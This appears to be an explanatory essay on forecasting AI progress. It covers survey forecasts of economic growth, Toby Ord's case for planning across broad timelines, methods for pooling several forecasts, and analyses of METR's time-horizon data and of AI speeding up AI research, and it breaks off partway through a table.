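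Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

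The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, averaged over the five years leading up to each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

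Even under rapid progress, with machines surpassing people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth by mid-century to be only one percentage point higher than in their overall forecast. Respondents gave reasons much like Narayanan and Kapoor's, including slow adoption and the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. An extra point of growth each year for 25 years would still make the economy about 27% larger than it would otherwise be.

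The survey's 38.6% probability for slow progress now looks high. METR estimated that by February 2026, the month the survey closed, models could complete half of its day-long software tasks. The comparison is loose, because METR does not require the AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person. The forecasts for a world of rapid progress do not depend on that probability, so this evidence affects them less. The sample is also a weakness, because Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts but ended up with 121, or one in forty, and only two of the economists came from the group they classed as well known.

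In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the investment writer Klement concludes from the survey that the economic impact will be "moderate at best". That fairly summarizes the medians, but a planner who prepares only for the median ignores much of the range that respondents gave. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' ranges for rapid progress, growth to 2030 ran from 1.2% at the 10th percentile to 6.4% at the 90th, and some AI experts forecast more than 10%.

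Individuals could also face large changes even if GDP growth is modest, so the GDP forecasts don't guarantee that anyone's job will survive. Economists expected that, under rapid AI progress, the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The survey attributes about half of that fall, equivalent to some 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth.

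Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity growth. Daron Acemoglu calculated that it would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year in the near term, while Anton Korinek has modelled a world with human-level AI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. Among the respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey, most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from beliefs about how soon such AI would exist. Even a perfect forecast of METR's chart would therefore leave much of the disagreement about growth unresolved.

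### Slow at first, then fast

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics accept that the effects have been gradual so far but doubt that they will remain gradual. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that impacts may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies.

Even a fast-growing effect of AI might be hard to see in early economic data. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises output by 0.1% this year and the contribution doubles annually. After three years it would be 0.8%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. After seven years it would be 12.8%. Someone who concluded from the third year's statistics that AI did not matter would have four years to discover the mistake, which is less than the lead time of some data centres.

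Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the assumption that the contribution doubles every year, because in their view institutions set the pace and do not double their speed. That seems more plausible for some industries than others. A software company can start using a better coding agent the week it comes out and check the results with its existing tests, but a medical device maker has to satisfy a regulator first, however good the agent is.

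## The case for planning across a wide range of dates

A planner can act without first settling whether AI progress will be fast or slow. In his essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues that most people should stop trying to work out which side is right. A timeline here is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level. Ord thinks everyone's timeline should be wide, and that people should plan for the whole range of dates it covers.

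He focuses on transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because AI on that scale would probably disrupt any plan still under way, so people will want their plans to pay off before then.

### Why the distribution should be wide

Well-informed people disagree by decades about when very capable AI will arrive. In early 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who is sure of either the late 2020s or the 2040s must believe that the forecaster who disagrees with them has almost no chance of understanding the question better than they do. Ord considers that belief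 unreasonable, especially as the people who disagree come from different fields and know different things.

Ord also points out that most forecasters are unsure. They often give an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that the event comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later. When Epoch AI summarised the leading forecasts of transformative AI in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave combined intervals that ran from years to centuries. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and the researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% between the two surveys. But in 2026 Ord's own 80% interval still ran from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He repeated both figures in an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026).

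### Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term

Daniel Kokotajlo is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Ord uses Kokotajlo's probability distribution from the start of 2026 for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then. His median was December 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

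Ord works out what this implied for successive US presidential terms.

| Presidential term | Chance that the milestone falls in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Any later term | 24% | |

The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood the forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen, since it could be next year or six terms away. He admits that this gives the forecast too little credit, but he prefers it to "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

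A forecaster who names a single year also risks losing credibility if the prediction hasn't come true by then. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, complains that The Guardian and other outlets implied it had been confident about 2027. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes without incident.

People who reduce their forecasts to single numbers can seem to disagree when they don't. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another answers that it will more likely take 10 or 20, but both claims are true on Ord's distribution.

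### Picking a convenient date, or waiting for certainty

A wide range of credible dates does not entitle a planner to pick whichever one suits them. Ord expects many government ministers to do this. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

Waiting for the experts to agree is no safer. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up until the events have begun, when only hurried and crude responses will be possible.

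In the July interview he describes what the town should do if some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. If it only plans an evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

Plans for a late arrival also have to account for how the world will have changed by then. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next, and a burst investment bubble may have put some of today's leading AI companies out of business. Ord gives the example of US restrictions on chip exports to China, which might work well if AI arrives soon, but by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build up its own chip industry.

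### Projects that take years to pay off

Ord used to think there was no time to write another book, because transformative AI might come first. He now thinks he overrated that argument. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting from the first plans, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Suppose a book that comes too late is worth nothing and a timely one is worth V. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

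0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × V = 0.8V

The risk of being too late therefore removes a fifth of the value, so a quick project would have to be worth more than 80% of V to beat the book. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of being too late is about one half, so the book would have to be worth twice as much as the quick project to match it. Ord thinks gaps of that size are common. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time even after they allow for AI.

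The calculation overstates the value of slow projects because it treats their full value as safe after five years. Suppose a project takes five years to complete and then pays the same amount every year for twenty years, unless transformative AI arrives and ends the payments. A rough interpolation between Ord's percentiles suggests that such a project keeps a little under half its value. A professional qualification is closer to this example than to Ord's case, which better fits a book that persuades a few important readers as soon as it appears.

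Ord's examples of slow projects all succeeded. One is Giving What We Can, an organisation he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Such examples are good evidence that slow projects can grow enormously, but little evidence of how often they do.

### Averaging several forecasts

Someone who wants to plan around several forecasts needs a way to combine them. The most common is a weighted average, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls a linear pool. The planner gives each forecaster a weight according to how far they trust them, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates

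p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Kokotajlo, Ord and Scott Alexander, for example, give different forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A straight line between his dates puts the chance at about 36% by the end of 2030, compared with 50% for Kokotajlo and about 20% for Ord. By the end of 2036, the chance is roughly 76% for Kokotajlo, 55% for Alexander and 44% for Ord.

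| Weights for Kokotajlo, Alexander and Ord | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35% | 58% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 41% | 65% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 36% | 57% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 29% | 53% |

Tripling one forecaster's weight relative to the others changes the 2030 figure by at most about six points. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance by 2030 exceeds 25%, the planner can take it without deciding which forecaster to trust most. If it is worth taking only above 35%, the decision depends on the weights, and the planner should say so.

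The choice of forecasters can matter more than the weights. All three forecasters take the possibility of transformative AI within a decade seriously. Adding a fourth who puts the chance by 2030 at 2% lowers the equally weighted average to 27%, below any figure in the table. Forecasts also go out of date. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast much earlier, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Raising his 2030 figure to 80%, for illustration, would lift the average of the original three from 35% to 45%.

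The three forecasters are also predicting different things. Alexander is predicting when AI could do most knowledge work, while Ord is predicting when AI will have doubled the pace of science. Some of the gap between their figures would therefore remain even if they agreed on how AI will develop.

Some forecasters combine the odds instead, multiplying them together and taking a root (the geometric mean). *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends this as the default, because it did better than plain averaging in two large tests. For the three forecasts above, it gives

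(1 × 0.56 × 0.25)^(1/3) = 0.52

which is a probability of 34%, almost the same as the plain average. The methods diverge when someone is nearly certain. If one expert says 10% and another 1%, the average is 5.5% but the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this case to argue for the plain average.

The better method depends on why the experts differ. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a monster under one of three beds. If one expert has almost ruled out the first bed and another has almost ruled out the second, their combined evidence points strongly to the third. The geometric method gives the third bed a probability of about 95%, but the plain average gives it only 50%. Plain averaging is right when one expert is correct and the planner cannot tell which. The dispute over AI looks more like this second case, because most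 of the forecasters have seen the same charts and read them differently.

Averaging can also make a forecast too wide. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that when experts' central dates differ, the combined distribution is more spread out than the individual forecasts are on average. This is useful if each expert is overconfident. But if their individual ranges are already about right, the average overstates the uncertainty, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). A planner who averages several forecasts as wide as Ord's may therefore assume more uncertainty than any of the forecasters expressed.

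### Whether to favour work on short timelines

Some people who work on AI safety accept Ord's wide distribution but think most of their colleagues should prepare mainly for AI to arrive early. They argue that the near future is easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that an early arrival would be more dangerous, leaving more risk to reduce. They also expect work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI arrives late, whereas a ten-year project achieves little if AI arrives in three years.

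The strength of this argument depends on how well the work carries over. Let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. Suppose slow work is worth 1 if AI takes longer than that and nothing otherwise, while fast work is worth k if AI arrives within five years and c if it takes longer. Fast work then has the higher expected value if

pk + (1 − p)c > 1 − p

Ord's p is 0.2. With that p, if nothing carries over (c = 0), fast work is the better choice only if it is more than four times as valuable in its own scenario as slow work is in the other. If fast work keeps half the value that slow work would have had (c = 0.5), it has to be more than twice as valuable. For someone who puts p at 0.5, fast work has to be more valuable than slow work if c is 0, and more than half as valuable if c is 0.5. Two people who agree on how valuable each project would be can therefore reasonably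 choose different ones because they assign different probabilities to the scenarios.

The value of k also varies with the kind of work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares the full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It agrees that people can probably reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more if automation comes early. But it estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a fast transition makes it more likely that a few people gain extreme power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

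Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because new projects cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly. For efforts to make the future better once humanity has avoided a takeover, Forethought favours timelines of more than ten years. These estimates come from what it calls a rough research note, and they depend on judgements about things nobody can measure, such as how much worse the future would be if authoritarian governments controlled more of it.

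Ord accepts that work on short timelines has special advantages, including that few people are doing it yet. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by giving an early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that the AI safety community has gone past hedging and is betting on an early date, though he is unsure because nobody has a full picture of its work. But he rejects advice that everyone should choose projects that pay off within a year or two. He told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to the risk of an early arrival, which hardly matters if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a shorter one.

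He would rather have people specialise, so that someone covers each plausible period without everyone having to cover all of them. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it.

Work on short timelines can also do harm if AI arrives late. Ord worries about people who give up their principles to win favour with whichever company or government currently leads. If AI takes until 2040, they may have given up those principles for influence over organisations that no longer matter.

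### When some experts know more than others

Weighting every expert equally is a poor method if some have better evidence. People inside AI companies can see models months before anyone else, and some forecasters have much better records than others. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

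This is a reason to weight the groups unequally, but not to give one group all the weight, because 18 months of short-range predictions are a limited test of who can foresee 2035, and company leaders gain when investors believe in fast progress. People who study the same evidence closely can also disagree. Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings about Anthropic, but later in November, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people were concluding too much from them. He pointed out that the findings concern the automation of AI research and leave open whether AI could get the data it needs to excel in other fields.

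Even a planner who trusts only one expert usually gets a wide range of dates. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 24% chance that the milestone would come after January 2037. Ord's point about the uncertainty within each forecast therefore holds despite this objection, though his point about disagreement between experts is weaker if some of them know much more than the rest.

### Whether a wide forecast excuses inaction

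An official who hears "somewhere between 3 and 100 years" may reasonably wonder what to do differently. Ord answers that they must prepare for every period that experts find credible, but knowing this may not be enough to change what governments do. Wiblin remarked in the interview that some people in government already have short or wide timelines, with almost no visible effect on government action. A wide forecast is also hard to prove wrong, since an arrival almost any time from 2029 to the 2120s would fall inside Ord's interval. The probabilities inside the interval are more useful than its end points; for example, a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years is larger than most risks people insure against.

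Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, sets a stricter test, in which each plan must be useful whether AI arrives early or late. The town with both an evacuation plan and earthworks would pass, but Ord's book would fail because it would be worthless if AI arrived within two years.

Ord can accept that failure because he is trying to improve the combined result of many people's work, and others are preparing for the early dates. If a household spends its savings because it expects the world to change by 2028, and the change comes later, other people's preparations for 2045 won't help it cover its rent. Its members can still take on a slow or quick project, as long as their income and savings would be enough if AI arrived at a different time.

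## Whether the data can show when growth will end

The measurements can't yet show whether growth is about to end, because an S-curve stays very close to an exponential until it has risen a good part of the way to its ceiling. This leaves planners with more dates to prepare for.

### How late the two curves separate

Suppose a quantity starts at a and doubles every d months. After t months it reaches

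E(t) = a × 2^(t/d)

An S-curve that starts at the same value and almost the same pace, but has a ceiling K, reaches

S(t) = K / (1 + (K/a − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

The table uses a start of 1 and a ceiling of 1,000.

| Doublings (t/d) | Exponential | S-curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

The percentage gap between the S-curve and the exponential is always about equal to the share of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached. When the S-curve is at 204 and the ceiling is 1,000, for instance, it is 20% below the exponential, and its growth rate has also fallen by about 20%.

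METR's estimates are far too imprecise to reveal a gap of 3% or even 20%. On its current test, GPT-5's time horizon is 214 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 117 to 480. The top of that interval is 2.2 times the estimate. With the same relative uncertainty, the interval around a point on the S-curve would still include the exponential until the S-curve had reached about 55% of its ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate is 12 hours, and its interval extends to 66 hours. With that much uncertainty, the interval would include the exponential until the S-curve had reached 82% of its ceiling and could rise only about another fifth.

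Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because all the models are tested on much the same tasks. A trend through a dozen models is more reliable still.

Data from more AI models does not make it much easier to estimate a ceiling from the early part of the curve. After five doublings in the example, the curves with ceilings of 1,000 and one million differ by only 3%. Small differences in the measurements can therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling, which METR gives as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its data.

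### The February 2026 plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 state-of-the-art models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which it gets less steep, is 6 June 2025. METR's own S-curve fit had put that point far in the future. Scott Alexander lists this Wharton team's curve as an example of forecasters calling a plateau too early.

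An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates at the time for OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, released shortly before and after the fitted inflection point, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling was around 200 minutes.

The two teams disagreed partly because they measured errors differently. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so a 20% miss on a 100-minute model counts 400 times as much as a 20% miss on a 5-minute model. The shape of their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models. The S-curve's typical error by this measure was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But only the S-curve was fitted to minimise that error, and both curves were scored on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues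 acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

They also proposed a model with two stages, in which a model's horizon h is

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is base ability, which comes from larger models and more data, and r is reasoning ability, which is zero for models not trained to reason step by step. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Both abilities follow S-curves over time. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and that reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

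Because base ability and reasoning multiply, a rise in reasoning can keep the total growing after base ability has flattened. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve flattens, and stops growing after the last one does. On this account, continued exponential growth needs another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and METR's extrapolation implicitly depends on one. Ge and colleagues present the plateau as a plausible alternative and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

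### How later models compared

The simple S-curve, which implied a ceiling of 200 minutes, was already out of date when the preprint appeared on 9 February, because the fit did not include METR's December estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6, whose estimate, since corrected, is about 12 hours. That is more than three times the ceiling, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above it. METR had changed its test in the meantime, and o3 scored 29% higher on the new version, but raising the ceiling by 29% would bring it to only 4.3 hours.

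The two-stage model took longer to test because it agreed with METR's exponential until July. METR's trend of doubling every seven months, extended from GPT-5's original score of 138 minutes, reaches about seven hours by then. In the model, reasoning ability would have been at about half its ceiling, leaving room for roughly one more doubling, to around 15 hours, unless base ability was still rising too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in November METR's updated test put recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, or 40 hours. That is well beyond 15 hours, though the comparison is rough because the new test has different tasks.

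These misses refute a ceiling of a few hours and the claim that growth had passed its halfway point by mid-2025. They do not refute an S-curve with a higher ceiling. They also do not establish METR's long-run exponential, which was too low as well. Starting from GPT-5's current score of 214 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives just under seven hours for February 2026, when METR measured 12 hours. Growth may still depend on new breakthroughs, because we cannot tell from a model's score whether it came from improving a known method or finding a new one.

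In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well. The table gives the average dates when each curve predicts 50% horizons of a month and of 125 years.

| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential, quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
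| Faster than exponential, power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Kwa objected that some of these curves would fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2. Moss refitted them with the older models included, and the four curves still scored about the same, although a single smooth curve fit poorly at a visible kink around mid-2024. Even a horizon of a working week would not rule out Moss's levelling-off curve, which allows growth up to somewhere short of a month.

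### How much depends on the tasks

METR's January 2026 revision showed how far the trend can move when the test changes. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The table gives METR's estimates in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old test | New test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
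| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Almost every new estimate lies inside the old interval for the same model. But although the models had not changed, the estimates fell for older ones and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the old doubling time implies about 21-fold growth and the new one about 48-fold.

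METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It considers the new set better, partly because 31 of the tasks take eight hours or more, up from 14. But METR has human times for only five of those 31, compared with six of the 14 before, so the measurement of the newest models now depends more on guesses about how long people would take.

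Those guesses are rough. In March, the statistician Alexander Barry examined the main sources of error for METR (2026) and found that 80% of the estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length. He also tried other reasonable analyses of the same results. Leaving out tasks whose text is public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks. Changing the shape of the curve that relates success to task length cut recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

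In one of his checks, Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Absurdly, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The better record on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% success at a shorter task length.

Results at 80% success are even less reliable. Moss got about 5 minutes for a model that was probably Opus 4.5, compared with METR's 42. A statistician who works with METR got figures about twice METR's for recent models. Part of the difference comes from how each analysis treats tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty.

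Errors like these affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was seven hours, METR's figure was too high by about three months of growth at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

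An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. According to Kwa, his colleague Tom Cunningham warned that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 if it has systematically misjudged the length of long tasks. If METR's times are right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be at 12 hours, growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would be 6.7 doublings instead of 7.7, and the doubling time would be about 15% longer. That would remove only part of the difference between the seven-month trend and the faster one since 2023. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

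The small number of tasks is a separate weakness. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the pseudonymous shash42, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for that year's leading models. One or two extra successes could so raise a model's horizon considerably. The problem got worse in 2026 as models became too capable for the test, and even in METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

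### The October 2026 re-analysis

METR's method assumes that each time the time people need for a task doubles, the task becomes harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

Their simpler statistical model replaces METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can bend but never falls. The other borrows from item-response theory, the method used to score standardised exams, and estimates a difficulty for every task as well as an ability for every AI. In it, the chance p that an AI of ability α completes a task of difficulty θ satisfies

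log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where β sets how strongly difficulty matters. A task's difficulty depends on its human time, but also on which family of similar tasks it belongs to and on chance. The model also allows for the fact that repeated attempts are not independent. An AI either passed or failed every attempt in 83% of cases, while independent attempts would have produced about 60%.

Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both models beat the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, because difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Some of the new estimates for those AIs fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

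The flat stretch covers much of the progress from GPT-4 to the first reasoning models, so the chart probably exaggerates how much AI improved in those years. The leading models were far beyond this stretch in 2026, so it has little bearing on whether growth slowed that year.

The exponential trend remains in the re-analysis. Neither METR nor Nguyen and Fithian use release dates to estimate horizons, so neither method forces the points onto a line, and Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge the growth. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability, rescaled, instead of its horizon, the chart was almost identical to METR's. METR may therefore be tracking general ability at software tasks quite well, even where its figures in minutes are inaccurate.

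However, nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond about 30 hours, where the January test ran out of tasks. If there is another flat stretch, the measured horizon could leap suddenly with little improvement in AI. If difficulty rises unusually steeply, growth in the horizon would slow even if AI kept improving at the same rate.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such charts on similar grounds. Lewis argues that to show AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, researchers need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is the same change in temperature, and that they have no such scale for AI. This is a strong objection to claims about intelligence in general, but it matters less to a software firm that only wants to know how long a task it will be able to delegate to AI next year.

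### What a real slowdown would look like

A low score is good evidence of a slowdown only if its whole interval lies below the old trend. Suppose growth slows by a share s, and the top of the interval is u times the estimate. If the planner knows the old trend exactly, the months needed before one model's score can rule it out are

m = d × log₂(u) / s

The table uses a doubling time d of 4.3 months. One column uses an interval that extends to twice the estimate, which was typical before models began to exceed what the test could measure. The other column uses an interval like Opus 4.6's.

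| Change in growth | Top of interval 2 times the estimate | Top of interval 5.5 times the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 4 months | 11 months |
| Slows by half | 9 months | 21 months |
| Slows by a quarter | 17 months | 42 months |

Data from several models would shorten these times, and uncertainty about the old trend would lengthen them. METR's experience suggests that a twofold change takes about a year to establish. In November it estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the interval still ran from 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A halving should take about as long to detect.

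The study also counted unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that growth jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Public data can also make growth appear to slow when it hasn't, if a company holds back its best model. Gaps in testing further delay the evidence. METR's earlier chart got its last new point in May 2026, and the updated results came in November, so growth could have stopped for several months without the chart showing it.

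A convincing slowdown would appear in several successive leading models, from more than one company, on a test where they still fail many tasks. Someone should also choose the starting date for the comparison in advance, because it is easy to find a slow stretch in noisy data afterwards.

A real slowdown should also appear in a second measure with different tasks. Two candidates are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks. Those agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The length of task they could do at a given success rate therefore at least roughly doubled in seven months, which is no sign of a slowdown.

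Tracking progress on work that needs judgement would need a separate data series. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. One round of results can't show whether that ability is growing, or how fast.

One published forecast is specific enough to test. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of computing power. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace Faisal reports from the November update, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. If growth fell back to threefold a year, a single model's score could show the change after about seven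 months using the narrower interval in the table, or about 17 months using the wider one.

Even a year without growth would not show that growth had ended. Chip density paused for years at a time before rising again. An engineer two years into one of those pauses would have had good evidence of a plateau but no evidence of when density would rise again.

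## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Scores from past models can't show when growth will end, so a planner may do better to ask what keeps it going. If AI now does much of the work of improving AI, growth could stay exponential or get faster, even when money and chips run short. If AI contributes little, developers need ever more chips, power and staff to keep up the pace, and shortages should eventually slow them.

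### How the feedback works

Economists often model research with a formula in which ideas get harder to find. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. In simplified form,

growth rate of S = k × R^λ / S^β

where k is a constant, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. While people do all the research, S can keep growing exponentially only if research effort does too.

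Once AI does the research, better software also supplies more research effort. If R rises in proportion to S, the growth rate is k × S^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and stays exponential if they are equal. If λ is smaller, growth slows down unless developers keep adding chips.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether a shortage of it would stop the feedback. It might if labour and computing power are complements, meaning that more of one is little use without more of the other. A developer with a million AI researchers and no spare chips would then produce many ideas it could not test.

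In July, two METR researchers published a note (METR, 2026) after working through a series of such models with seven other economists. They wanted to know whether to expect capability growth to accelerate.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall AI progress to go twice as fast. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. She estimates that if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which means researchers have to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods. The table applies these assumptions to several cases.

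| Researchers work faster by | Methods improve faster by | Overall research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2–1.3 times |
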